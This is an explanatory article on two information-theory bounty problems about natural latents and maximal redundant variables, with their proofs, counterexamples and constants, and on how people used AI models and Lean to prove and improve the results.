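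A guarantee of 17.7 bits is usually worthless, because much simpler latents do better. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, noted that a constant or a copy of one observable always achieves an error of at most

min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ]

The theorem gives new information only when all three quantities exceed its guarantee. Since I(X1;X2) and H(X1|X2) add up to H(X1), one of them is at most half the entropy of X1, and the same goes for X2. A guarantee of 17.7 bits is therefore useful only if each observable has more than 35.4 bits of entropy, which requires about 46 billion equally likely values. With a guarantee of 0.96 bits, four equally likely values can be enough.

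The theorem does better with large observables that share a lot of information and also each have a lot of private information. If a little noise blurs the common half of the earlier pair of 2,000-bit strings, a constant and a copy still have errors of about 1,000 bits each. With C = 1771, the theorem improves on them if some stochastic latent has a total error below 0.56 bits. With C = 96 the threshold is 10.4 bits, and with C = 2 it would be 500 bits.

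The constant also affects translation between observers. Suppose Alice's stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits and Bob's latent mediates exactly. Bob's uncertainty about the deterministic latent is then at most C × 0.01 bits, and his best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half that number. With C = 2, he would be wrong at most 1% of the time. With C = 96 the limit is 48%, and with C = 1771 the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit his error.

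### The terms of the bounty

In the bounty's terms, with a single limit of ε on each stochastic error, the theorem limits each deterministic error to 3Cε.

| C | Guarantee from a stochastic total of 0.01 bits | Limit on each error in the bounty's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 17.71 bits | 5,313ε |
| 698 | 6.98 bits | 2,094ε |
| 96 | 0.96 bits | 288ε |
| 5 | 0.05 bits | 15ε |
| 2 | 0.02 bits | 6ε |

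The theorem meets two of the bounty's requirements, since its bound shrinks to zero with ε and holds for large errors as well as small ones. The third requirement was a factor of about 2 or 3, and the theorem's factor is much larger. Wentworth and Lorell had closed the bounty a year earlier, so they never had to judge whether that was close enough.

Lorell compared 1771 with the factor of 9 in that failed proof, but 1771 is a factor on the total error, while *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed a limit of 9ε on each error separately. The new theorem's limit on each error was 5,313ε. Recovering 9ε from the bound on the total would require lowering C to 3.

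The conversion is loose, though, because it allows for the worst case, in which the stochastic errors are all equal and the whole deterministic error falls on one condition. A direct proof about the largest error might give a smaller factor. For functions of the observables, the coin and the careless clerk rule out 2ε but not 3ε, because the ratio of largest errors there is about 2.7.

### Lowering the constant

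Lorell's first priority after posting the proof was to bring C down to somewhere between 2 and 5. Readers started on this almost immediately. One used Claude Fable to lower C to 698 and submitted the change to Lorell's repository. A later submission lowered it to 96, and its author was optimistic about reaching single digits soon. Another reader opened a prediction market on how low the constant would be by the end of September, with two extra weeks for verifying proofs.

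Going from 1771 to 96 makes the guarantee about 18 times tighter. This is a real gain for the long bit strings. For two coin tosses, it makes no difference unless the stochastic total is below about 0.01 bits, because a constant latent already has an error of at most 1 bit. That explains why one reader asked Lorell whether a constant of 500 would be useful to him or whether he needed one in the single digits.

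A single distribution can prove a lower bound on C, whereas an upper bound must hold for every distribution. To find a lower bound, a researcher picks a distribution, finds the lowest total that a deterministic latent can achieve, and divides it by the total for a stochastic latent. The stochastic latent doesn't have to be the best one, because a better one would only raise the ratio.

Harwood and Gillen had already found a ratio of about 1.82 for the coin and clerk example. Lorell's experiments repeatedly gave about 1.838, and he thought the true constant was close to that. A reader doubted this, asked whether anyone would be interested in a Lean proof of a value above 1.9, and then published a repository with a lower bound of 1.948.

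The true constant therefore lies between 1.948 and 96. Most of that range probably comes from loose steps in the proof, because nobody has found a distribution with a ratio anywhere near 96. But there is little reason to treat 2 as the upper limit, since experiments repeatedly produced 1.838 and that was not the limit either. A single distribution with a ratio of 2.1 would rule out 2, and the best candidates may have more values than anyone has searched reliably.

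### Holding mediation fixed

One reader disliked the theorem's use of totals. A total allows a trade. The deterministic latent can explain less of the shared information than the stochastic one did, provided that it makes up for this elsewhere. The reader wanted to forbid the trade by requiring a deterministic latent Γ with no more mediation error than the stochastic latent Λ:

I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ)

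and with redundancy errors that are at most a fixed multiple K of the stochastic ones:

H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ K · [ I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ]

This stronger theorem is false for every K, as Claude Opus 5 showed when another reader gave it the problem. It would have been attractive because a researcher could have removed the noise from a latent without losing any of its power to explain the data.

The counterexample uses the coin and the clerk again. With a small probability λ, the latent reveals the toss, X1. Otherwise it is blank.

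When the latent is blank, it explains nothing, so the mediation error is (1 − λ) · 0.50 bits. When it reveals the toss, someone who has seen only the record learns 0.50 bits from it on average, so the redundancy error given the record is λ · 0.50 bits. The redundancy error given the toss is zero, because someone who has seen the toss learns nothing about the record from the latent.

For any λ above zero, a deterministic latent that explains at least as much cannot be constant, because a constant's mediation error of 0.50 bits is slightly too high. By the ring argument, every other function of the toss and the record has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.50 bits. A copy of the toss has a total of exactly 0.50 bits, so it is the best choice.

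| Probability λ of revealing the toss | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy | Best permitted deterministic redundancy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 100 |

The ratio is 1/λ, so it has no upper limit. The clerk's error rate doesn't matter either, because it affects both redundancy figures equally.

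#### Why a random latent has an advantage

The latent in this example is usually constant but occasionally copies the toss. Its value shows which of the two it is doing, so each of its errors is exactly the weighted average of the constant's error and the copy's error. On a graph of mediation error against redundancy error, the constant and the copy are two points, and a random latent can reach any point on the line between them by adjusting λ. A deterministic latent is a function of the toss and the record, so it can't copy the toss only 1% of the time. Deterministic latents therefore occupy only a few scattered points on the graph, and if the limit on mediation error is slightly below the constant's error, a deterministic latent has to be the copy.

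Totals avoid this problem because the total error is also linear in λ, so it is lowest at one end of the range. Switching therefore never gives a lower total than the better strategy alone. In this example the random latent's total is 0.50 bits for every λ, and a constant does just as well.

The problem also fades if the same situation occurs many times. Suppose there are 100 independent coins, each with its own record, and the random latent reveals each toss with probability 0.01. A deterministic latent that copies the first toss and ignores the other 99 has the same mediation and redundancy errors as the random latent. This doesn't work with a single coin, because the latent can't copy only part of a toss.

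#### Relaxing the limit

The simplest repair is to allow a little extra mediation error, η. If η is 0.05 bits, a constant is permitted whenever λ is at most 0.1, and the ratio in this example stays below 10. But a fixed allowance leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the stochastic latent improves, and the bounty was meant to exclude such errors.

Another version allows the deterministic mediation error to be some multiple of the stochastic one, such as twice as large. Claude pointed out that its example doesn't refute this version. A factor of two permits a constant whenever λ is at most one half, so the ratio stays below 2.

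A different latent refutes it. Let the toss and the record be copies of a hidden fair coin, each independently wrong 45% of the time. They disagree 49.5% of the time and share only 0.00007 bits. The hidden coin mediates exactly, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.014 bits. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the deterministic latent must mediate exactly too. A constant latent doesn't, because the toss and the record share some information, and every other function has redundancy errors of about 1 bit or more. That is about 70 times the hidden coin's total, and the ratio grows without limit as the copies get noisier.

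This case is consistent with the theorem about totals, because a constant latent has a total error of only 0.00007 bits. The deterministic latent's error is so large because the latent is required to remove a negligible dependence.

#### Weighting the errors

Claude also suggested keeping the totals but giving mediation a weight, w, so that a researcher could decide how much unexplained information matters. The conjecture is that for each w there is a constant C(w) such that some function Γ satisfies

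w · I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C(w) · [ w · I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ]

for every latent Λ. The machine-checked theorem is the case w = 1.

Any other fixed weight also has a finite constant, because changing the weight from 1 to w changes the ratio between two weighted totals by at most a factor of w, or 1/w if w is less than 1. C(10) and C(0.1) are therefore both at most 960. The main question is how much smaller these constants could be, and in particular whether one constant could work for every weight.

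The same noisy copies show that no single constant works for every weight. If w is 14,000, a constant latent has a weighted total of about 1 bit, and so does a copy of the toss. The hidden coin has no mediation error, so the weight doesn't change its total of 0.014 bits, and C(14,000) must be at least 70. Repeating the calculation with noisier copies shows that C(w) must grow at least as fast as about 0.6 times the square root of w when w is large. The existing theorem gives an upper bound proportional to w, so there is a wide gap between the two bounds. This example doesn't rule out a single constant for weights below 1, so one may still exist.

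The reader who had proposed fixing the mediation error accepted that the strict version was false. They were considering a weaker version, which they still found cleaner than the sum but had not yet stated formally.

### More than two observables

The translation theorem of Wentworth and Lorell covers any number of observables. Mediation then means that all of them are independent given the latent, so that the probability of a combination of values is the product of the separate probabilities:

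P[X1,…,Xn|Λ] = P[X1|Λ] · … · P[Xn|Λ]

The error is the amount by which the separate entropies given Λ, added together, exceed the joint entropy given Λ.

Redundancy can be generalized to more than two observables in more than one way. Under **strong redundancy**, any single observable gives as much information about the latent as all of them together. Under **weak redundancy**, any one observable can be left out without losing information about the latent, but recovering the latent may take all the rest. The two conditions are the same for two observables, because leaving one out leaves exactly one.

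An example with three record books shows how far apart the conditions can be. The first two books each record an independent fair coin toss, and the third records whether the tosses match. Any two books determine the third, so the full contents of all three are an exact weak natural latent with 2 bits of information. But any two books are independent, so only a constant can be worked out from every book separately, and a constant leaves 1 bit of dependence among the books unexplained.

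Weak redundancy is enough for translation when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's latent is a function of any n − 1 of the observables. Given any value of Bob's latent, the observables are independent, so any combination of their individually possible values can occur. We can therefore get from one combination to any other by changing one observable at a time. Alice's latent can't change at any step, because the n − 1 observables that stayed the same determine it, so it has only one possible value given Bob's.

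Under strong redundancy, an observer who has seen only one observable can still work out the latent. If the observables are 50 separate patches of a gas, for example, a thermometer in any one patch is enough to measure the temperature.

A reader extended Lorell's theorem to any number of observables, mainly with the help of GPT-5.6, and published the proof in Lean. The constant in the extended theorem depends on the number of observables.

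The extension is also a small example of a risk that Lean can't remove, which is that a valid proof can be of a different theorem from the one intended. The reader had checked the formal statement and definitions and was happy with them, then noticed that the theorem was about weak redundancy when they had meant to prove it for strong. The theorem still applied to strong stochastic latents, because these are also weak ones, but it guaranteed only a weak deterministic latent.

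The reader soon updated the files to cover both conditions and the versions in between, where a fixed number of observables can be missing and whichever ones remain are enough to recover the latent. With five observables, for instance, there are separate bounds for losing any one, two, three or four.

We could avoid the dependence on n by combining many observables into two large groups and applying Lorell's theorem with the constant of 96. But the resulting natural latent depends on the grouping. If we combine the second and third record books, the natural latent is the toss in the first book. If we combine the first and second instead, it is the record of whether the tosses match.

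## The second bounty: does a largest redundant variable always exist?

On 6 May 2025, two weeks after announcing the first bounty, Wentworth and Lorell offered a second for a proof that any two observables have a maximal redund. A redund is a variable about which either observable alone gives as much information as both together. It may contain noise, and unlike a natural latent, it doesn't have to explain everything the observables share. A maximal redund has all the information about the observables that any other redund has.

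Suppose two newspapers report the same football match. Both give the final score and the scorers, but each has its own interviews. The score is a redund, and so is the name of the first scorer. The maximal redund would be everything a reader could learn about the match whichever paper they read.

The conjecture is true when the conditions hold exactly. It is false in the approximate form that the bounty required.

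### What the bounty asked for

Let ε be the largest redundancy error that a variable can have and still count as a redund. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* asked for a proof that any X1 and X2 have a variable Ω that meets three requirements:

- **It is a redund.** I(Ω;X1|X2) and I(Ω;X2|X1) are both small.
- **It captures every other redund.** For every redund Γ, I(X1,X2;Γ|Ω) is small, so once we know Ω, the observables tell us almost nothing more about Γ.
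- **It is nearly a function of the observables.** H(Ω|X1,X2) is small.

As with the first bounty, "small" meant at most a small fixed multiple of ε, and someone who found a counterexample could earn part of the money. Wentworth and Lorell also said they might split the money among people who posted important steps.

A variable can easily meet two of the requirements. A constant is a redund and a function of the observables, but it captures nothing. A copy of X1 is also a function of the observables, and it captures every redund to within ε, because I(X1,X2;Γ|X1) equals I(X2;Γ|X1). But the copy includes whatever is private to X1, so it may not be a redund. The hard part is removing the private information without losing anything that some redund contains.

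A proof would originally have earned $1,000, because it would also have settled the first conjecture. When Wentworth and Lorell claimed the first bounty themselves in August 2025, they reduced the prize to $500. They hoped a largest redundant variable would let them restate the Telephone Theorem in terms of natural latents and make natural latents easier to compute.

### Why it would settle the first conjecture

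Suppose the second conjecture holds with some multiple K, and Λ is a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε. Λ is then a redund, so Ω captures it. We can show that Ω is a deterministic natural latent in three steps:

1. Each observable nearly determines Ω. For X2, H(Ω|X2) = I(Ω;X1|X2) + H(Ω|X1,X2), which is at most 2Kε. The same is true for X1.
2. To bound the mediation error of Ω, bring in Λ: I(X1;X2|Ω) ≤ I(X1;Λ|Ω) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Ω). The first term on the right is at most Kε, because Ω captures Λ.
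3. The other term is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Ω|X2), because learning Ω can't create more dependence than X2 leaves uncertain about Ω. This is at most ε + 2Kε.

The mediation error is therefore at most (3K + 1)ε. If K were 2, Ω would have redundancy errors of at most 4ε and a mediation error of at most 7ε.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the second conjecture requires every pair of observables to have a maximal redund, and the first gives no useful guarantee for observables without a good natural latent.

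### The exact case

When ε is zero, the block label from the exact case of the first conjecture is a maximal redund. The blocks are the connected groups formed by linking each value of one observable to the values of the other that can occur with it. Either observable alone determines the label, so the label is an exact redund and a function of the observables.

It also captures every other exact redund, Γ. All the values in a block give the same probabilities for Γ, so once we know the block, knowing more about the observables can't improve our prediction of Γ.

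This proof doesn't use mediation, so the observables may still be related within a block. Suppose two record books start with the same date. One book then gives the result of a coin toss, and the other gives a clerk's record of that toss, which is wrong 11% of the time. The blocks are the dates, and the date is the maximal redund, but the books still share 0.50 bits of information that the date doesn't explain.

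### Two measures of common information

Information theorists have studied this block label since 1973, when Gács and Körner asked how much two people could agree on without communicating. Each person sees one item from every pair in a long series of independent pairs, such as many tosses and their records. Each then computes an answer from what they saw, and the two answers must match with high probability. The **Gács–Körner common information** is the largest number of bits per pair on which they can agree.

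It might seem that a long series and a small allowance for mistakes would help, but Gács and Körner proved that they don't. The best the two people can do is to name the block of each pair. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, write the measure in two equivalent ways:

C_GK = max H(Q) = I(X1;X2) − min I(X1;X2|Q)

Here Q can be any variable that each observable determines exactly. The second form shows that the mutual information exceeds C_GK by the mediation error of the exact maximal redund.

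The **Wyner common information**, which measures the simplest full explanation of the correlation, also has two forms:

C_W = min I(X1,X2;Q) = I(X1;X2) + min [I(Q;X1|X2) + I(Q;X2|X1)]

This time Q can be any exact mediator. The gap between C_W and the mutual information equals the total redundancy error of the simplest exact mediator.

The measures can differ greatly. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of two cameras pointed at an elephant, one in front and one behind. Neither picture determines any detail of the other with certainty, so C_GK is zero. The mutual information is large, because someone who sees the front of an elephant can guess a lot about the back. C_W is larger still, because a full explanation needs the elephant's exact position, including details that neither camera shows clearly.

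When both gaps are zero, the block label is an exact natural latent. Otherwise, there is a tradeoff, which *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* describes as a range of entropies between the largest redund and the smallest mediator. Within this range, changing the latent's entropy reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

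### How one rare link destroys the exact answer

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran illustrate the weakness of the exact measure with two observables that each have four values, divided into two groups of two. Usually both observables take values in matching groups, and every combination within a group is equally likely. With probability δ, they take values in different groups.

If δ is zero, there are two blocks and the label carries 1 bit. If δ is even slightly above zero, the rare combinations connect everything into one block. The table shows how the three quantities change, in bits.

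| Probability of a mismatch, δ | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |

At δ = 0.001, the exact maximal redund is a constant, even though each person can name the other's group correctly 999 times in 1,000. X1's group is an approximate redund with an error of only 0.011 bits.

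To measure such almost-common information, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran added a helper who sees both sides and can send each person a message. They proved that, over a long series of pairs, the two people can agree on information described by a variable Q if the helper sends one of them I(Q;X2|X1) bits per pair and the other I(Q;X1|X2). These two amounts are the redundancy errors from the theory of natural latents, so two people could agree on an approximate redund with at most ε bits of help each per pair.

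They also proved that the achievable combinations of the three stochastic errors change only slightly when the distribution changes slightly. A single rare link therefore doesn't eliminate approximate redunds, as it does exact ones. But there are many approximate redunds, and a single variable has to capture them all.

### Why we can't just combine all the redunds

One reader suggested using all the redunds together as Ω. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this was the right idea and works in the exact case, but that in the approximate case the combination would have far more entropy given the observables than any single redund.

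Part of this entropy is noise, because unrelated coin tosses count as exact redunds. We could remove it by keeping only the combination's information about the observables.

Private information also accumulates, and it is harder to remove. Suppose X1 is 100 random bits, X2 is unrelated to it, and ε is 0.01. A variable that reveals one bit of X1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank has a redundancy error of 0.01 bits, so it counts as a redund. If we combine 1,000 such independent variables for each bit, they reveal almost all of X1, so the combination has a redundancy error of nearly 100 bits.

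This isn't a counterexample. When the observables are independent, no redund can have more than 2ε bits of information about them, so a constant captures every redund to within 2ε.

### Many noisy pairs

Another reader first proposed testing the conjecture numerically. The plan was to train one redundant variable to hold as much information as possible, then train other redundant variables to differ from it and from each other, and check whether the first still captured their information. The reader abandoned the plan after thinking of a counterexample.

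The counterexample relies on what the reader called "toxic" shared information, which can't be separated from private information. For example, a clerk might record a coin toss but sometimes get it wrong. A copy of the toss includes everything the toss shares with the record, but also the information lost through the clerk's errors.

Suppose there are n independent coin tosses, each with its own record that is wrong with probability p. X1 is the list of tosses and X2 is the list of records. Let h(p) be the entropy of an event with probability p. Each single toss is then a redund with an error of h(p), so set ε = h(p). If one record in 1,000 is wrong on average, ε is 0.0114 bits.

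Ω has to capture all n tosses. A copy of the whole list has a redundancy error of nε, which is 1.1 bits for 100 tosses and 11.4 bits for 1,000. The multiple of ε grows with n, but the conjecture requires it to be fixed.

The reader pointed out that this argument didn't rule out a better choice of Ω, which might drop nearly all the private information while keeping nearly all the shared information. Closing the gap required a proof that removing private information always also removes shared information, at a rate that doesn't shrink to zero. The reader thought this was obviously true but tedious to prove, and posted an unchecked attempt by OpenAI's o3 model.

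#### Closing the gap

The missing step follows from results in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, which studies the same three errors. Suppose the conjecture holds with a multiple of K:

1. Ω leaves at most Kε bits of uncertainty about each toss. Its mediation error is therefore at most nKε, and its redundancy errors are at most Kε each.
2. For any latent over n independent copies of a pair, there is a latent over a single pair whose three errors are each at most 1/n as large. So some latent over one toss and its record has a mediation error of at most Kε and redundancy errors of at most Kε/n.
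3. This is true for every n, so the redundancy errors can be as close to zero as we like. The set of achievable errors includes its limits, so some latent has redundancy errors of exactly zero and a mediation error of at most Kε.
4. But every combination of toss and record is possible, so they form a single block. A latent with no redundancy error then says nothing about them, and its mediation error is the full mutual information, 1 − ε.

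This is a contradiction whenever Kε is less than 1 − ε. If the clerks make one mistake in 1,000, the contradiction rules out every K up to 86. It rules out larger values if the clerks are more reliable, so no fixed K works for all observables.

The clerks need to be reliable. With the usual error rate of 11%, ε is 0.50 bits. A constant leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each toss, which is only 2ε, so the individual tosses wouldn't rule out a constant if K were 2.

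Hypercontractivity, a sharper relative of Hölder's inequality, shows how many pairs are enough to break the conjecture. For noisy coin tosses, it implies that a latent's two redundancy errors add up to at least 2p times its information about the observables, however many pairs there are. Suppose the clerks make one mistake in 1,000 (p = 0.001) and K is 10. Ω then has at least 0.886 bits of information per pair, so its redundancy errors total at least 0.00177n bits for n pairs. The conjecture requires a total of at most 0.228 bits, so it fails once there are 129 pairs.

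### A message that sometimes gets lost

A different reader later announced a simpler counterexample. X1 is a message of n random bits. X2 is the message as received, which is blank with probability q and otherwise complete. Each bit of the message is a redund with error q, because the recipient lacks it only when the received message is blank.

The reader argued that a maximal redund would need an error of order nq, because it would have to contain the whole message even when X2 is blank. But a copy of X2 has a smaller error. It captures every redund to within that redund's own error, as any copy of an observable does. Its only redundancy error is h(q), the sender's uncertainty about whether the message arrived, which doesn't depend on the message's length.

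The example still refutes the conjecture, because h(q) is not a fixed multiple of q. It is about 8 times q when one message in 100 is lost, 11 times q for one in 1,000, and 21 times q for one in a million.

For long messages and small q, no other variable avoids this growth. Suppose all of Ω's errors are at most Kq. Because messages are lost only with probability q, Ω can contain at most K bits of information about a lost message. But when a long message arrives, Ω must usually contain almost all of it. Someone who knows the message can therefore tell from Ω whether it arrived. For small q, this gives them roughly q · log₂(1/q) bits of information, which exceeds Kq for any fixed K once q is small enough.

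This failure is much milder than the one with many pairs. When one message in a million is lost, a copy of X2 has an error of only 0.00002 bits, whatever the message's length. A weaker conjecture, with h(ε) in place of a fixed multiple of ε, could still hold in this example. With many noisy pairs, the unavoidable error grows with n while ε stays the same, which rules out any bound that depends only on ε and shrinks to zero with it.

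### Possible repairs

The reader who proposed the noisy pairs also suggested ways to change the conjecture. One was to let the allowance for Ω grow with the amount of shared information it contains, which the reader defined, for two observables, as

SH(Ω) = H(Ω) − H(Ω|X1,X2) − the larger of Ω's two redundancy errors

For a copy of n tosses, this is n(1 − ε). The copy's redundancy error is nε, so the error per shared bit is the same for 1,000 tosses as for one. The copy is as pure as the single tosses it captures and would qualify under the revised conjecture.

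But a larger allowance weakens the guarantee. If Ω contains 1,000 shared bits and the allowance is 1%, it could also contain 10 private bits, enough to hold a concept that the other observer lacks.

The reader also suggested applying the same standard to the other redunds, by requiring a minimum value of SH(Γ)/H(Γ), the fraction of a redund's entropy that is shared. This change alone causes a new problem. Suppose the observables have 99 bits in common and X1 has another 1,000 private bits. A variable containing the common bits and any one private bit is 99% shared, so it counts as a redund. To capture every such variable closely, Ω would have to contain nearly all 1,000 private bits, leaving only about 9% of it shared. The capture requirement would therefore also have to be proportional. The common bits alone would then be enough, because they miss only 1% of each of these redunds.

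A third suggestion was to restrict the conjecture to observables with a suitable structure, such as a sparse hierarchy in which each variable is directly related to only a few others. The reader thought physics might favour this kind of structure. This restriction would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about our world and not every possible probability distribution. But someone would have to define the structure precisely and show that it excludes long lists of noisy pairs. Such lists don't seem unusual, since two cameras with independent noise in each pixel could produce something similar.

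### What the August 2026 theorem implies

Lorell's machine-checked theorem doesn't mention maximal redunds, but it does provide one whenever a good natural latent exists. Let Γ now be the deterministic latent from the theorem, and R any redund with errors of at most ε. Because Γ is a function of the observables,

I(X1,X2;R|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Γ) + 2ε

So if Γ mediates well, it captures every redund. If some stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, the theorem with a constant of 96 limits each of Γ's errors to 288ε. The observables then determine Γ exactly, Γ is a redund to within 288ε, and it captures every other redund to within 290ε. A smaller constant would tighten these bounds.

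The second conjecture is therefore true, with a large multiple of ε, for the observables that matter most to the theory of natural latents. It can fail in the counterexamples because they have no latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy with errors close to ε. The open problem is to find a weaker guarantee for observables like these that is both true and useful.

When Lorell announced the theorem, a reader asked in the discussion of *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* whether there had been any progress on redunds, including on rephrasing the conjecture. Lorell replied only about the new proof. The bounty announcement still offers $500. The original statement can no longer be proved, so any payment would have to be for a counterexample. Wentworth and Lorell said that whether they paid for one would depend on how thoroughly it ruled out similar theorems. By that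 standard, the noisy pairs have the stronger claim to the bounty, but the reader who proposed them did not prove the decisive step.

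## Who answered the bounties, and what AI systems contributed

Neither bounty thread records a payment. Readers settled the second conjecture by finding counterexamples to it as stated, but no reader proved the first. Lorell proved it himself, with language models, almost 16 months after he and Wentworth had offered money for a proof.

When the two of them closed the first bounty in August 2025, they wrote that they would accept the $500 themselves as a bonus for solving the problem. The two added "Nope, nevermind" to the notice after Gillen and Harwood found the error, but didn't say whether the money was on offer again.

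### Work on the first conjecture

The readers who tried the first problem in 2025 seem to have worked on it in their spare time. The one who proposed the bag of 32 coins began by checking they had understood the question. The one who tried clustering eventually decided they probably lacked the right skills for a proof. When someone pointed out a false claim in the XOR example, its author took two weeks to reply and still hadn't found time to recheck the calculation.

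Wentworth helped them by correcting misunderstandings and posting his technique for limiting the information lost by rounding. He tagged Harwood and another reader, David Johnston, so they would see it, and offered to tag anyone else who was interested. The discussion made it much clearer where the difficulty was, but nobody turned it into a proof.

Gillen and Harwood put in far more work than any other outsiders that year. The bounty had closed by the time their Dovetail project began, so there was no prize to win. Harwood and Gillen acknowledge that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, paid for Harwood's part. The $500 bounty would have paid them $25 an hour between them for just the 20 hours they needed to find the flaw. In January 2026 they were still working on the conjecture part time.

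Their most valuable contribution was to show that the problem was still open. The bounty paid only for writing a proof, so nobody had a financial reason to check one. Most comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* were congratulations or questions about the method, and the reader who explained the theorem with a foggy mirror analogy had read only the recap of the problem. Almost two months passed before anyone reported the error.

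More people joined in after Lorell published his Lean files in August 2026. A GitHub user called satchlj published the extension to any number of observables and the lower bound of 1.948 on the constant. Another, AlexisOlson, rewrote the whole proof with a constant below 7, crediting work by Lorell and by two people named as Satya and Jeremy. Nobody had offered a prize for a smaller constant. One contributor said they had spent many tokens on the problem but little of their own time, and called it a fun challenge. (Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies meter use of their models.)

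### Work on the second conjecture

The reader who proposed the long list of noisy coin tosses had already spent a while on almost the same problem in their own research. They were pessimistic about solving it, because information theorists had tried for years to define redundant information in general and had only managed special cases. The bounty gave this reader somewhere to post a counterexample.

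Grisha Pochuev contributed the example of a message that sometimes gets lost. He posted a preprint and verification code, and asked Wentworth and Lorell how they assessed his argument under the bounty's provision for counterexamples.

Other readers improved the statement of the problem. The announcement defined a redund with diagrams and KL divergences, and one reader worked out that the conditions amount to limits on conditional mutual information, which they found much easier to use. Another couldn't tell from the diagrams how to combine "there exists" and "for every", so they rewrote the conjecture in ordinary logical notation. Wentworth and Lorell also added a note explaining "approximately deterministic function", because the question had come up twice.

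### What the AI systems did

The table lists the attempts whose users described them publicly.

| Date | System | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini | Complete a reader's rounding argument | No proof |
| 2025 | OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 | Calculate errors in the XOR example | Their user's own code later supported the result |
| 2025 | o3 | Prove the missing step for the noisy coin tosses | Its user didn't check the attempt |
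| October 2025 | An unnamed language model | Help with the chainability theorem | A short, correct proof |
| By August 2026 | Claude Fable | Prove the first conjecture, then formalize it | No result its user trusted after about three weeks |
| July–August 2026 | Unnamed frontier models, with Lean | Prove the first conjecture | A machine-checked proof with C = 1771 |
| From August 2026 | Claude Fable | Lower the constant | C = 698 |
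| From August 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Extend the theorem to more observables | A machine-checked proof |
| From August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Test a stronger version of the theorem | A counterexample |

In 2025 the models mostly did small jobs, and their users had to check the results. The reader who corrected the XOR example was keeping track of how useful language models were for research, so they asked whether a person or a model had made the mistake. The commenter replied that they had made the mistake themselves and had used the models only to write code for the calculations.

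Checking a model's argument was harder than checking its code. The reader who posted o3's attempt at the missing step said it looked right at a glance, but they were too tired of hunting for hidden mistakes in the model's work to verify it. An unchecked argument doesn't help much, because someone still has to do the slow work of checking it.

The October 2025 result was more useful. Wentworth and Lorell had already tested the inequality numerically and sketched a possible structure for a proof. The model helped them find a proof a few lines long, which anyone familiar with the log-sum inequality could check. In a footnote, they said this slightly raised their estimate of how useful such models were in their work.

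By the summer of 2026, Lorell and at least two other people were asking models for the entire proof. One was the person who spent three weeks with Fable. The other was a reader who had been setting models to work on the conjecture, without success, to use up a weekly allowance of tokens before it reset. Both mentioned this only when they congratulated Lorell. Other people may have failed without telling anyone, so nobody can calculate how often such attempts succeed.

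Lorell may have succeeded partly because he used Lean from the start. He built his experiments around it and could discard failed steps as he went, whereas the Fable user asked for an informal proof first and tried to formalize it later. Lorell also knew the problem better than almost anyone. One success and two known failures are too few to show which mattered more.

Lorell chose the theorem, set up the process and decided what to try next, but the models produced an argument that he and Wentworth had failed to find in more than a year.

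Harwood and Gillen forecast a year or two for an automated prover. It took seven months, although a person directed the models throughout.

Progress was much faster after that. While some readers were lowering the constant, one contributor used exact computer arithmetic, without Lean, to show that it must be above 2. AlexisOlson proved in Lean that a factor of two is enough if both observables are binary. It is unclear how much of this AI did, because several of the announcements didn't name a model.

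Lean also made it easier for strangers to build on one another's work. One contributor checked another's files on their own computer and predicted a better constant in the message reporting the result. In October 2025, by contrast, Gillen and Harwood needed several days to be sure of one error, and Wentworth and Lorell then needed time to convince themselves of it.

### Did posting the conjectures help?

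The best argument that it did is that people could work on the first conjecture without knowing or caring much about alignment. The conjecture involves only two observables, a latent and three error terms. A reader can test it on a pair of coin tosses without deciding whether an alien would share our concept of a tree.

The contributor who spent so many tokens on the problem doubted that it was "particularly important for the broader natural abstractions agenda". This is a reason to be cautious about the theorem's value. It also shows that a precise conjecture can attract useful work from someone who thinks other parts of the agenda matter more but finds the problem interesting.

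Readers of the original announcements had to follow links to learn the diagram notation, though, and several misunderstood part of the question. One thought that the redundancy conditions only required each observable to be equally informative about the latent, when each must also be as informative as both together. Wentworth could correct this in a comment, but a language model working alone might have proved the wrong theorem. The Lean version was much harder to misunderstand.

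Lorell published a complete proof along with the Lean statement, and improving a proof is usually easier than finding one, so the faster progress may not be due to Lean. The readers who lowered the constant could look for a wasteful step in a working proof, whereas those who tried the bounty in 2025 had nothing similar to start from.

The models had also improved. Resolution, the nonprofit that Lorell compared his method to, points to the rapid progress of coding agents since late 2025 and to later results in mathematics, including a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. If Wentworth and Lorell had first posted their conjecture in July 2026, a reader with a good model might have proved it within weeks. Lorell might also have found the same proof if they had never posted the conjecture. He had a strong reason to try, because he and Wentworth had been stuck on it for months and wanted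 to use the result.

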